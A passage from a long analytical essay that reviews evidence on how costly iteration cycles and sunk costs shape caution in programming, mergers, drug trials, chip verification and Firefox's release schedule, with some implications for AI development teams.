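| Seconds of computing, algebra program | 1,266 | 907 |
| Seconds of computing, maze program | 229 | 191 |

The hours include waiting time, so the longer totals under batch don't show that people thought harder. But programmers who had to wait used 28% less computing on the algebra program and 17% less on the maze. Sackman and colleagues suggest that people at a terminal may deliberately use machine time for trial and error, to save themselves effort. That would fit both the caution hypothesis and the Russian programmer's story about learning to think a program through when computer time was scarce.

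This is weak evidence. The difference in computing time was not statistically significant, and the difference in hours was clearly significant only after the researchers adjusted for how quickly each person wrote code. Individual programmers differed far more than the two conditions did. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6. With only twelve people, one or two slow ones could change the averages a great deal. Nine trainees in the same paper used less computing time when they worked interactively, whereas the experienced group used more.

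All twelve programmers wrote their code away from the computer, whichever way they later debugged it, so the trial didn't compare the methods at the stage when planning might have prevented the bugs. Everyone also worked until their program passed a fixed set of tests, so the results don't show whether a slow cycle led to better programs.

Butler Lampson, a Berkeley computer scientist who had worked on a time-sharing system, criticised an earlier report on the twelve programmers in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*. He argued that the sample was too small to give reliable numbers and that the terminals were slow. Changing one line in a program as long as the algebra one meant recompiling the whole program, which took 10 or 15 minutes at the terminal but would have taken about ten seconds on a better system. The trial therefore compared slow cycles with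 even slower ones, and an experiment with fast cycles might have found a larger difference.

Lampson also gives the prices needed to judge whether trial and error was careless. Time on a comparable computer cost about $350 an hour, and a programmer cost at least $10 an hour. On the algebra program, people at a terminal used an extra 359 seconds of computing, which would have cost about $35, and saved 15.7 hours, worth at least $157. The real saving was smaller, because some of those hours were spent waiting and a programmer could have used them for other work. Still, Lampson advised letting the machine do the dirty work, and on these figures the programmers were right to experiment more when experimenting was cheap.

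### Sunk costs in the laboratory

All of these people were deciding how to act before they had much to lose. Other researchers have studied how people behave after they have spent the money.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer published the best-known early experiments on the sunk-cost effect in 1985. They defined it as a stronger tendency to continue something after investing money, effort or time in it. In one of their questions, people imagine that they have paid for two ski trips, one more expensive than the other, and expect to enjoy the cheaper one more. They then discover that both trips fall on the same weekend. Having paid more for the other trip still made people significantly more likely to choose it.

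The ski trip is a poor model of an engineering project because the skier has already paid in full. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, separate two kinds of decision that earlier researchers had mixed together. In a utilisation decision, someone chooses whether to use a thing they have already bought. In a progress decision, the kind developers mostly face, someone who has paid for part of a project chooses whether to spend more to finish it.

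Roth and colleagues combined about 100 comparisons from earlier research (98 in their abstract, 100 in their tables). They measured the difference between groups in standard deviations, a measure of the ordinary spread between people. The average effect was 0.58 for utilisation decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, a difference that could be due to chance. An effect of 0.44 means that a typical person who had invested a lot was keener to continue than roughly two thirds of those who had invested little or nothing.

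A longer gap between paying and deciding weakened the sunk-cost effect when people were choosing whether to use something they had bought, but strengthened it in progress decisions. That would make it a bigger problem for chip designers and others whose projects last for months. Familiarity with economics made no significant difference in either kind of decision, so telling engineers about the sunk-cost fallacy may not help much. For progress decisions, the effect was smaller among people who weren't students, which suggests that student experiments exaggerate how strongly it affects professionals.

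The progress figure may partly reflect sound reasoning. Roth and colleagues describe an experiment by Garland in which people became steadily more willing to fund a project as more of its budget had been spent. But when most of a project's budget has been spent, there is usually less work left to do, which is a good reason to finish it. The restart rule in the theory section would often favor finishing it too. Researchers have been arguing for decades about how much of the apparent sunk-cost effect is a preference for completing things that are nearly done.

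Most of the sunk-cost comparisons come from imagined scenarios, and studies with real consequences have less consistent results. In Zambia, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro sold households a water purifier at different prices and found no evidence that people who paid more used it more. In a computer game designed by Friedman and colleagues, players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure. Most ignored what the voyage had cost them when they decided whether to keep digging.

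Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found that the more participants had initially invested in a project, the less likely they were to put in more money to continue it. This is the reverse of the usual sunk-cost effect, which returned when the researchers used hypothetical scenarios instead.

They think a dislike of risk or loss could explain this. Someone who has already lost a large amount on a project may be unwilling to gamble more on it, especially if they judge the project on its own rather than as part of their total wealth. Past spending can therefore make people quit too soon as well as carry on too long, but the commitment hypothesis predicts only that they carry on too long. A team would be quitting too soon if it abandoned a sound training run because it had already used too much of the budget.

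A newer experiment shows that real stakes don't always remove the usual sunk-cost effect. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) asked people to invest effort instead of money. Participants chose whether to take on "projects", each with a stated chance of success between 40% and 60% and an arithmetic problem to solve. They believed each successful project could earn them a dollar. Some projects turned out to need a second problem, and participants could then continue or give up.

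Bogdanov and colleagues found, with 36 people in a laboratory and again with 89 online, that people were more willing to solve a problem to continue a project they had already worked on than to solve a similar one for a new project. When the next problem was hard, they were also more likely to continue if the previous one had been hard than if it had been easy. However, people reached the second problem only after agreeing to the first, which weakens the evidence. Someone who accepts a hard problem may be feeling energetic, and so be more willing to accept another regardless of the effort they have already put in.

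Past spending probably influences people, but the experiments don't show that it reliably makes them persist. The effect is clearest when people only imagine the decision, which is the situation least like a real project.

### Company mergers that became more expensive by chance

Field data have the same weakness as the arithmetic experiment, and it is usually worse. A company that pays more for something probably expected more from it, so if the company keeps it longer, the reason may be that expectation rather than the amount paid. To isolate the effect of the amount paid, a researcher needs the price to change after the company has decided to buy.

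*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) found such a case in mergers where the buyer pays with its own shares. Many of these contracts fix the number of shares the buyer will hand over. The deal then takes about 105 days on average to complete, during which the dollar value of the shares can rise or fall.

Suppose a company worth $1 billion, with shares at $10 each, agrees to buy a smaller business for 10 million shares, then worth $100 million. If the stock market rises by an unexpected 8.5% before the deal closes and the buyer's shares rise with it, the purchase costs $108.5 million. The dollar price has risen even though the buyer is giving up the same fraction of itself and nobody has learned anything new about the business.

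Guenzel doesn't use the movement of the buyer's own shares, because they might have risen on good news about the merger. He uses the movement of the whole stock market, adjusted for how closely the buyer's industry usually follows it and for the growth that investors would normally expect. The cost shock is then:

cost shock = unexpected market movement × fraction of the price paid in shares × (value of the deal ÷ value of the buyer)

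In the example, this is 8.5% × 1 × 0.1, or 0.85% of the buyer's value. Guenzel collected the terms of 279 such deals in which an American company later resold the whole business, and matched them with similar deals in which it did not. He then compared deals made in the same year but completed after different market movements.

Companies that happened to pay more were slower to sell. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of cost shocks reduced the rate of later sales by a relative 8% to 9%. If 100 companies would otherwise have sold in a given year, about 91 or 92 did.

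If a rising market affected later sales for some reason other than the price paid, such as by changing business conditions, market movements should matter even when they don't change what the buyer pays. Guenzel found no effect on later sales from market movements in the three months after each deal was complete, when the price could no longer change. He also found no detectable effect from movements between signing and completion in mergers where the contract fixes the price in dollars and adjusts the number of shares. It also seems unlikely that the result arose because buyers pulled out of deals that became too expensive, leaving only the most enthusiastic. Buyers rarely pulled out after the market had risen, and the result held when he removed the deals most at risk of withdrawal.

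The effect seems to depend heavily on whether the chief executive who made the deal is still in charge. Among businesses that were eventually sold, the same increase in cost lowered the rate of sale by 13% under that executive, but by only 7% under a successor. The estimate for successors is so uncertain that the true effect may be zero. A successor runs the same company and can see the same purchase price, but didn't agree to pay it.

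Guenzel takes this as a sign that the cause is psychological. Another possible explanation is that executives are protecting their reputations, since selling a business that cost more means admitting to a larger loss. He tests this by looking at younger executives, who have more of their careers ahead of them, and finds no stronger effect. But age is a crude measure of concern for reputation, because older executives may care just as much about being remembered for a bad deal as younger ones do about their next job.

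The delay was fairly short. Guenzel estimates that companies whose purchase had become more expensive by chance sold it an average of 87 days later than they otherwise would have, with a median delay of 38 days. Their shares did about 3.9% worse than their industry's over that period. He treats the loss as only suggestive, because poor results might have finally persuaded them to sell. The chance price changes were also small, typically around 1% of the buyer's value, so a larger sunk cost might have a larger effect.

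This is the best evidence that experienced executives escalate their commitment when real money is involved, and it is much stronger than the laboratory evidence. However, it concerns companies holding on to something they own, which is different from engineers deciding whether to finish building something.

### Drug trials and managers' incentives

Drug development is closer to engineering. A company tests a new drug on people in three phases. Phase I mainly checks whether the drug is safe, Phase II looks for signs that it works, and Phase III is a larger trial to confirm the result before regulators decide whether to approve the drug. Each phase is a commitment point, and the company can stop before any of them.

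Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with young ones that had not yet brought a drug to market. The young companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their drugs produced much less promising results in Phase II and were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. The pattern was stronger among young companies with plenty of cash.

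Guedj and Scharfstein explain these companies' spending on weak drugs by their managers' incentives. The manager of a company with only one promising drug has little reason to admit that the drug is failing, while a manager with several can drop one and still have work to do. The spending can look like the sunk-cost fallacy because the companies seem to be spending more on weak drugs after already spending so much.

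Suppose the next trial costs $20 million and gives a weak drug one chance in twenty of being worth $200 million. The expected payoff is $10 million, so shareholders would lose $10 million on average by going ahead. But the manager doesn't pay for the trial, and going ahead keeps the company alive, preserves the manager's job for another two years and leaves a small chance of success. Past spending doesn't affect this choice, because the manager would make it even if all the earlier trials had been free.

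Economists call this an agency problem, because the person making the decision has different interests from the people whose money is at stake. It can look exactly like escalation from outside, but the remedies differ. Reminding the manager to ignore sunk costs would achieve nothing. Giving them a second drug to work on, or a guarantee of another job, might solve the problem.

Cash seems to make it easier for companies to persist with a project, whatever their reason for persisting. Guenzel found that the effect of a chance cost increase was about 13% at companies with ready access to finance and about 6% at those without it. A company short of money may have to give up a failing project even if its managers want to continue.

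An agency problem is hard to infer from a company's choice of projects. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects in the United States, points out that companies choose which compounds to test partly for commercial reasons, such as how profitable the market is likely to be. A weak drug for a common and untreatable cancer may be a better commercial choice than a strong one for a disease that already has good treatments. Guedj and Scharfstein reduce this problem by studying only cancer drugs, but cancers also differ in how many patients they affect and how well existing drugs work.

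### What carries over to AI teams

The planning experiments probably apply to AI developers in a general way. People changed how they worked in response to delays of a few seconds, and it would be odd if a team facing months of delay didn't. But a puzzle solver can work out the effect of a move in advance because the rules are known, whereas nobody can work out in their head how well a new training recipe will perform. AI researchers have to replace some of this thinking with small experiments, so the benefit of planning depends on how well results from a small model predict the behaviour of a large one. Extra preparation also doesn't always improve the attempt, as in the block puzzles where people planned more but didn't need fewer moves.

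The experiments are much less useful for predicting behavior around public releases, because in all of them the person who made a bad move also suffered the consequences. The undo experiment therefore gives no reason to expect developers to be especially careful before publishing weights they can't recall.

Guenzel's results are more useful for deciding who should be able to stop a project. If the person who approved an expensive run is the most reluctant to abandon it, a company could let someone else decide when to stop. The evidence is only suggestive, because companies don't replace their chief executives at random. An outsider who knows less about a training run might also stop a good one by mistake. Delay matters more in AI than in mergers, since keeping an unwanted business for an extra 38 days is a minor error for a company that has owned it for years, but 38 days could be a large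 part of a training run.

The drug company data suggest that a company's willingness to drop a project may depend as much on how many alternatives it has as on how much it has spent. A start-up with one model and investors waiting for results resembles a young company with one drug. A large AI company developing several models should find it easier to drop one, although the leader of a single project there may feel just as exposed as the head of a start-up.

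A researcher could separate these explanations in AI by comparing companies that found the same fault halfway through similar training runs but had rented their computing at different prices. If a restart would now cost the companies the same, and their managers had equally good alternatives, greater reluctance to restart among those that had paid more would be evidence of escalation. Such pairs may exist because rental prices change, but outsiders would need to know what each company had paid and what it knew about the fault when it decided whether to restart.

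## Chip design surveys: heavy testing and frequent failure

Each attempt at making a chip has been expensive for decades, and since 2007 many chip designers have reported in surveys how much they test and how often their chips fail. Engineers spend about half of a project checking the design, yet in 2026 only one in twenty of those working on custom chips reported that the first version made was good enough to put into production.

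### From a design to a chip

Engineers begin by describing in code what the chip should do on each tick of its clock. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) explains how this code becomes hardware. The team tests the code and then freezes it, allowing only bug fixes. Software converts the code into logic gates, and engineers use more software to place the gates on the chip and wire them together. After final checks on timing, power and manufacturing rules, the team sends the design to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory then takes three to four months to make the chips.

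Verification means checking, before tape-out, that the design does what it should. Engineers do this mostly by simulating the circuit in software, feeding it inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. They can't write every test by hand, so they define which inputs are legal and have software generate millions of them at random.

Simulations of large chips are too slow to run much of the chips' software. Some teams therefore load the design onto an emulator, a machine built to imitate chips quickly, or onto FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips that engineers can reprogram after manufacture. According to Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification*, 24% of projects used emulators and about 30% used FPGA prototypes in 2016.

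A formal proof tool tries to prove mathematically that the design always obeys some rule, for example that a signal never stays on for more than three clock cycles. If the rule can fail, the tool produces an example of how. Unlike trying inputs one at a time, a proof covers every possible input, but only for the rules that someone thought to write down.

Faults that survive these checks are expensive. SemiAnalysis puts a full set of masks at hundreds of thousands of dollars for the older 90- to 45-nanometre processes, more than $10 million at 7 nanometres and close to $40 million at 3. A respin at 3 nanometres could cost up to about $40 million in masks, depending on how many the correction affects. It would also take three or four months in the factory, on top of the time to find and fix the fault. For a company selling AI chips, the delay may cost more than the masks. Wong and colleagues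 say even three months can cost billions of dollars.

### The 2026 survey

Siemens, which sells chip design software, runs the main survey of verification with Wilson Research Group. The *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), from Siemens's training site Verification Academy, covers 604 participants, 320 working on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs. Verification took roughly half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule.

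First-silicon success means that a chip goes into production without a respin. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification, reports that 5% of the 320 custom-chip participants achieved it, down from 14.4% in 2024. That is only 16 people, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, because the margin of error in a random sample of that size would be about two and a half percentage points.

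The longer trend is less reliable. Foster told Semiconductor Engineering, in *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, that the first-time success rate had historically been around 30%, then fell to 24% and then to 14% in 2024. But the drop to 14% coincided with a change in who answered the survey. According to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, the surveys up to 2022 recruited from industry lists, including the academy's own members, while those from 2024 used a commercial provider that screened people for relevant experience. The new method seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems, who may hear about respins that a specialist in one part of the chip would not.

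Siemens's accounts of this change conflict. Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes that year's sample as drawn from industry lists, the method the later document says Siemens replaced. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is safer because both surveys recruited participants in the same general way, although many in 2024 skipped some questions.

Siemens also has a commercial interest in the results, since a company worried about respins may buy more verification tools. It left its account team's customers off the recruitment lists and paid Wilson to carry out the survey. These steps reduce the risk of a biased sample, but Siemens could still interpret the results in an alarming way. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Verification Fails To Keep Up*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a rival toolmaker, questions the numbers, saying his company's own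 survey looked "not quite as bad", though the trend was in the same direction. His doubts carry some weight because Synopsys would also benefit from worry about respins. All these figures are engineers' own reports, which nobody has checked against factory records.

### Why so much testing finds too little

Chip projects spend about half their time on verification, but this may not reflect caution, because the share has barely changed as failures have become more expensive. It was 46% in 2007 and 55% in 2016 in Foster's surveys, and about half in 2026. Over those years, the price of masks for the newest processes rose from hundreds of thousands of dollars to tens of millions, although many survey participants work on older processes.

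Staffing fits the caution hypothesis better. In 2007 the average project had 4.8 verification engineers and 7.8 designers at its peak. By 2016 it had 11.6 verification engineers and 10.5 designers, raising the number of verification engineers per designer from 0.6 to 1.1. But chips had also become more complicated, and a more complicated chip needs more checking whatever its masks cost.

Time spent on verification includes time spent fixing the bugs it finds. Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule*, a toolmaker's summary of the 2024 survey, reports that verification engineers spent 47% of their time on debugging, up from the 39% that Foster reported for 2016. A team with a badly written design could therefore look very careful if judged only by its verification hours.

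Foster attributes the failures to a change in the kind of complexity chips have. Modern chips combine several processors with their own software, security features and specialised circuits for AI. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a product can fail when everything runs together under real conditions, even if each part passed its checks and the software started up correctly on an emulator.

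If this is right, the cheap tests that stand in for a real chip are missing important faults. Dinesha Rao of the toolmaker Cadence says in the same discussion as Schirrmeister that engineers have no way to run system-level tests before tape-out, and that the best way to run them is on a real chip. In the testing-frequency formula, this means a useful test now costs almost as much as an attempt, so the first chip is partly a test.

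Foster warns that the survey doesn't show that any of these changes causes the failures. He bases his case on several measures that rose together, including more processors, more AI circuits and more respins that engineers attribute to software or security. But the same pattern would appear if the survey had reached more people who design AI chips. Teams making processors and AI accelerators participated in particularly large numbers in 2026, so part of the fall in success might come from the sample including more difficult projects.

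Earlier results support the idea that testing works on the faults it targets. In Siemens' *Part 12* (2019), Foster reports that logic faults contributed to fewer respins than in 2012. First-silicon success still fell because more chips failed for other reasons, such as signals arriving at the wrong time or voltage dropping inside the chip. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* describes a similar pattern in 2024. Logic faults were steady or falling as a cause of respins, while problems with yield, reliability, safety and security were rising.

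Some of the decline may come from haste. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that companies that used to make one chip every 18 months now wanted four or five a year, without hiring enough people for the extra work. More testing can also take more time than it saves. Suppose a respin takes six months, and three more months of checking would raise the chance of avoiding one from 5% to 15%. The checking would save only 0.6 months on average. To save the three months it takes, it would have to raise the chance by 50 percentage points. So although a slow cycle is a reason to test, a company in a race may do better to tape out early and learn from the chip.

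Semiconductor Engineering reports that large companies designing chips for their own use budget for a respin, and Schirrmeister says some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. He adds that a chip may work correctly but use too much power or run too slowly to sell. The 95% of participants who did not report first-silicon success therefore include some who had planned to revise their first chip and some who revised a working chip to make it more profitable.

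Habit may matter too. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster argues that carmakers, cloud companies and other newcomers to chip design often underestimate verification, and that those used to shipping software quickly and patching it later struggle to adjust. If so, a team doesn't become careful as soon as its cycles become more expensive, because it first has to learn what an expensive failure is like. However, Foster gives no separate success rate for these companies, and they are potential customers for his employer's tools.

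Respins are also relevant to the commitment hypothesis. A company that pays for one has chosen to go back after tape-out, so frequent respins are hard to reconcile with the idea that designers usually accept the faults they find. They do accept some, however. Schirrmeister jokes that he has never seen a functionally correct chip, only chips that work if the user avoids the faults on a published list. He says some chip companies nearly went out of business because of a faulty chip, and survived by persuading software engineers to avoid the combinations of operations that would make it fail. The surveys measure how often teams respun a chip, but not how many known faults they chose to leave unfixed, which we would need to know to measure persistence.

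### Chips that engineers can reprogram

FPGA teams are the best comparison group in these surveys. They do similar work with many of the same methods, but they can change a design without making a new chip. If expensive cycles lead teams to test more beforehand, FPGA teams should test less.

FPGA teams seem to check their designs less thoroughly before laboratory testing than custom-chip teams do. Verification Academy's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says many FPGA teams do as little checking as possible before they load the design onto a real chip in the laboratory, and its *Raising the Bar in Mission-Critical Verification* says many still use laboratory tests as their main form of verification. Semiconductor Engineering's *Trends In FPGA Verification Effort And Technology Adoption* says that in the 2020 survey, FPGA teams' methods before the laboratory were about where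 those of custom-chip teams had been seven years earlier.

Sigasi's figures for 2024 show how the two groups differed:

| | FPGA projects | Custom-chip projects |
|---|---|---|
| Use UVM, the most common framework for building simulation tests | Nearly 50% | Nearly 80% |
| Verification engineers' time spent on debugging | 47% | 47% |
| Design contains at least one processor | 65% | 84% |
| Design includes security features | 62% | 83% |
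| Project follows a safety standard | 63% | 44% |
| Project is behind schedule | More than two thirds | 75% |

The gap in UVM use exaggerates the difference in care, because FPGA teams also use two other frameworks, in about 35% and 28% of projects. Custom chips are also more likely to contain processors and security features, which give engineers more to check. Safety standards ought to increase testing too, but they are more common among FPGA projects. The 2026 figure of roughly half of project time covers both groups, so it doesn't show whether custom-chip teams spend a larger share.

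This reasonably supports the caution hypothesis, but it doesn't show that FPGA teams are careless. A real chip runs a design far faster than a simulator can, so testing in the laboratory early may be the most efficient way to find faults. Trial and error at a terminal was probably the most efficient way for the programmers in Sackman and colleagues' experiment too.

Adoption of formal methods is also growing among FPGA teams, by about 7.5% a year according to Sigasi's summary, even though engineers can still reprogram the chips. The cost of each cycle therefore can't be the only reason teams check more before lab testing. Verification Academy attributes the pressure to complexity, arguing that minimal checking worked for simple FPGAs but is becoming impractical now that many contain whole systems.

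The 2024 failure rates for FPGA and custom-chip projects are similar, but they measure different things. In the FPGA report, 87% of FPGA projects had at least one serious ("non-trivial") bug that reached production. About 86% of custom-chip projects needed a respin, which happens before full production. A custom chip that went through three respins and then worked perfectly for customers would count as a failure by the respin measure, but not by the escaped-bug measure used for FPGAs. The respin figure would also leave out a chip that went straight into production with a serious fault.

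FPGA projects have no respin count because changing an FPGA design doesn't require new masks. Siemens' *Part 2*, on the 2022 survey, uses escaped bugs as a substitute. It reports that only 16% of FPGA projects had none, and calls this worse than the first-silicon success rate for custom chips. A fair comparison would need either the number of serious faults in custom chips after sale or the number of major revisions FPGA teams made in the laboratory.

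Faults in FPGAs are not always easy to repair, either. When a technician opens a military or aerospace system to update its FPGA, the whole system has to go through its checks again. Comparing aerospace teams with other FPGA teams would keep the technology the same while varying the difficulty of repair, though aerospace regulators also demand more testing for other reasons.

### Do smaller chips get less care?

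Siemens' *Conclusion* (2015) reports that in the 2014 survey, 34% of designs with more than 80 million logic gates achieved first-silicon success, compared with 27% of those with fewer than 5 million. The difference was statistically significant, and the result surprised Foster. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017) reports that smaller designs were again less likely to succeed in 2016.

A natural explanation is that teams take less care when less is at stake. Small designs had fewer verification engineers per designer, and their teams were less likely to use four common techniques, including random simulation and measuring how much of the design the tests had reached. In 2016, projects that used more of these techniques were more likely to succeed on the first try.

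Doing less checking on small designs could be sensible if they tend to use older manufacturing processes, which have cheaper masks. Suppose more checking would raise a small design's success rate from 27% to 34%. If the masks for a respin cost $500,000, the improvement would save $35,000 on average, which would not pay for much of an engineer's time. If they cost $30 million, it would save $2.1 million. Including the cost of delay would raise both amounts, but a team that checks the cheaper chip less may still be weighing the cost of checking against the expected savings, as a careful team would on the expensive chip.

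The surveys can't confirm this because they sort projects by gate count, not by the cost of failure. A small design on an advanced process may need very expensive masks. Small projects may also belong to companies that test less because they can't afford a verification team, even if a respin would hurt them badly. And large designs often reuse blocks already tested in earlier products, which could help them succeed whatever the team does. Foster says only that weaker verification might be a contributing factor. The best test would compare small designs on cheap and expensive processes, made by companies of similar size.

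Foster also compared projects in 2016 that followed a safety standard with those that didn't. He expected the stricter process to prevent more bugs, but concluded that it did not necessarily do so for either custom chips or FPGAs. Safety features add complexity of their own, so a more careful team can still have as many faults.

### The Pentium and Blackwell

The surveys record how projects turned out, but not what a company does when it finds a fault. Two well-known cases, one at Intel and one at Nvidia, are examples of how companies have responded.

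Intel's Pentium processor had a fault in its division circuit, which looked up values in a table that was missing five entries. By Intel's estimate, the fault affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so a billion random tests would have had about one chance in ten of finding it. An attempt to prove that the circuit always divides correctly would have failed and exposed the fault.

Intel's engineers found the fault in 1994 and prepared a correction for later chips, but the company kept selling the flawed ones without telling customers. After the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered the fault independently and made it public, Intel at first replaced chips only for people who could show they needed accurate division. In December it offered everyone a replacement and took a $475 million charge.

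Intel then greatly expanded its use of formal proof, especially for arithmetic circuits, and in some later processors proof replaced much of the simulation of the units that carry out calculations. This is better evidence of caution than a comparison between companies, because the same company changed how it checked the same kind of circuit after learning what a fault could cost. Formal tools were also improving, however, so that experience may not explain the whole change. Intel was also responding to the cost of replacing chips that customers already owned, which was far greater than the cost of new masks.

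Intel's decision to keep selling the flawed chips fits the commitment hypothesis, but it may not have been escalation. If managers expected almost nobody to notice the flaw, they could have thought continuing was cheaper than a recall, even if they ignored past spending. In that case, their mistake would have been underestimating how customers would react.

Nvidia changed the design of Blackwell, its new generation of AI chips, before full production. In August 2024 it was preparing to sell the chips and had already sent samples to customers. In a written statement quoted by The Next Platform (2024), chief financial officer Colette Kress said Nvidia had changed the chip's mask "to improve production yield", meaning the share of chips on each wafer that work. CRN's *Nvidia* mentions reports of a delay of three months or more. It is less clear that Nvidia missed its own schedule. The company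 had promised shipments in the second half of the year, and Fortune (2024) noted that shipments in the fourth quarter would still meet that promise, though late in the period.

The repair probably made financial sense. Nvidia expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the fourth quarter, and Quartz reports that demand was well above supply, so it could probably sell any extra chips. If quarterly revenue was $3 billion, about 1.3% more working chips would bring in another $40 million, enough to pay for a full set of masks even at the 3-nanometre price. The delay would have cost more than the masks, but low yield would have limited sales anyway. Nvidia went through another expensive cycle because keeping the low-yield design would have been expensive too.

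Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the chip had needed no functional changes, but an engineer on the project who answered the Siemens survey might still have had to report a second spin.

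## What changed when software releases and rocket tests became cheaper

Chips have never been cheap to remake, so surveys of chip designers can't show what a team does when its cycles get cheaper. Software companies have been through that change, and the best-documented case is the web browser Firefox. In 2011 its developer, Mozilla, switched from releasing a major version about once a year to one every six weeks.

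### Firefox moves to a six-week cycle

Under the old schedule, a feature that missed one major version of Firefox could wait a year for the next. Mozilla changed the schedule partly because it was losing users to Google's Chrome, which released new versions much faster.

Under the new schedule, Mozilla released a version every six weeks by working on several at once. Each version took at least 18 weeks because it spent six weeks in each of three test channels before its public release. About 100,000 developers and contributors used the first channel, 1 million people used the second and 10 million used the third. The version then went to more than 100 million ordinary users.

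*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from before and after the change, using the crash reports that Firefox sends to Mozilla. It found no significant difference in crashes per day, or in bugs reported per day after a release, but when the six-week versions crashed, they did so sooner after the user opened them. A follow-up, *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014), gives the typical time before a crash as 360 seconds, down from 660.

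That difference may have little to do with the schedule. Of the 25 public releases in the older group, 23 were minor updates, nearly all of them to Firefox 3.6, which Mozilla had been repairing for months. In the newer group, 5 of the 11 public releases were new major versions, which would be expected to be less stable. A Mozilla engineer told the researchers that the drop began around Firefox 4, the last version on the old schedule, and probably came from other changes in that version. *Rapid releases and crashes*, a blog post from inside the project, gives 1.6 crashes per 100 daily users for Firefox 4, 1.4 for Firefox 5 and 1.6 for Firefox 6, though a colleague warned in the comments that such rates were unreliable.

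Developers fixed bugs faster on the new schedule, in a median of 6 days instead of 16, but they fixed a smaller share of them. They fixed at least half of the bugs reported after release in almost every older version, but in none of the six-week versions. An engineer explained that the hard bugs now moved on to later versions. The gain in speed looks larger than it was because the median leaves out bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

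Testing changed more than crashes did. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, 2015) analysed 312,502 test results from 2006 to 2012. Most came from people following written instructions, such as visiting two sites and checking that the back button worked.

| | About a year between major versions | Six weeks between major versions |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs per day (median) | 51 | 127 |
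| Test runs per major version | Mostly 35,000 to 50,000 | Usually under 9,000 |
| Different tests used on one version | Almost 1,100 for Firefox 4 | 270 for Firefox 5, falling to 100 for Firefox 12 |
| People who ran tests, all versions together | 6,010 | 105 |

Testers were busier than before, but they checked far fewer things in each version. An engineer told the researchers that the team had "cut the fat" to concentrate on the areas most likely to break. He liked the narrower focus. But with fewer volunteers, he said, Mozilla often didn't hear about problems until after a release, so the first people to install a new version were in effect testing it.

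This fits the caution hypothesis, which predicts less testing before each release when a bad release is easier to correct. But the actual change was smaller than the recorded one. Mozilla automated many of the simpler tests when it switched, and those dropped out of the data. It also nearly doubled its team of contract testers. When Mäntylä and colleagues adjusted for the time between releases and for the project's general development over the years, they still found fewer distinct tests and fewer testers on the new schedule. The rise in test runs per day disappeared, so it seems to have come only from the shorter gaps between releases, since some tests have to run before every release.

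Firefox 10 was released under the new six-week schedule but received more testing than the versions around it. Companies had complained that they couldn't keep up with the updates, so Mozilla promised to maintain this version for 54 weeks. Some of the extra testing came from the security updates that Mozilla kept issuing for it, but the same people, using the same tools, tested more when users would have to keep a version for longer.

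The new schedule also made it easier to leave features out of a release. Engineers told Khomh and colleagues that they had less incentive to cram in unfinished features, and that disabling a faulty one had become more acceptable. A feature that missed one version had to wait only six weeks for the next, so its developer lost little by holding it back. This is some of the best evidence for the commitment hypothesis in software, because the fault and the team can stay the same while the delay from holding a feature back gets shorter. However, it rests on interviews with two engineers, the only ones who replied of the six contacted.

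At about the same time, Mozilla also started projects to reduce crashes and memory use, and the average number of people changing the code each month rose from 145 to 227. Each release also came to take less work partly because Mozilla released more often. Under the old schedule, parts of the release process happened too rarely to be worth automating. The engineers said the first few fast releases were painful, but the repetition gave them a reason to automate the work. A study of Firefox therefore can't treat the drop in work per release as an outside change to a team whose habits stayed the same.

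### How a staged rollout limits the damage

Firefox's channels are a form of staged rollout. Large online services also release each update in stages, often over hours or days. Engineers first install it on their own machines or give it to a small group of users, called a canary after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. They wait for information to come in, then release the update to larger groups, often called rings.

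During each wait, monitoring software compares users who have the update with those who don't. It typically tracks crashes, error messages, response times and some measure of whether people can still do things like complete a purchase. If a measure passes a limit that engineers chose beforehand, the system stops the rollout automatically. Setting the limit in advance matters for the commitment hypothesis because people who have spent months on the update don't have to decide during the rollout whether a result is bad enough to stop it.

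The last step is rollback. If the service runs on the company's own computers and the previous version is still available, engineers can switch users back to it within minutes. Rollback is harder if the update has changed stored data into a form the old version can't read, and harder still if the software runs on customers' machines.

Suppose a service has 100 million users, and an update fails on a kind of phone that 5% of them use. Releasing the update to everyone at once would expose 5 million people to the fault, while releasing it first to 1% of users would expose 50,000. The staged release prevents 99% of the harm if the company notices the fault and stops before widening the release.

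A very cautious first stage, with few users, protects more people from an obvious fault but can miss a subtle one. Suppose a program normally crashes 1.6 times a day per 100 users, as Firefox 4 did, and an update raises this to 1.7. In a group of a million, daily crashes would rise from about 16,000 to 17,000. Chance would usually move the total by only a hundred or two, so the increase would be obvious. In a group of 10,000, daily crashes would rise from about 160 to 170, which is well within the normal variation.

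Staging also delays updates, some of which are urgent. A company that takes a day to roll out a security fix in stages leaves most of its customers exposed for that day. The pressure is greatest for companies that sell protection against new attacks.

### The CrowdStrike update

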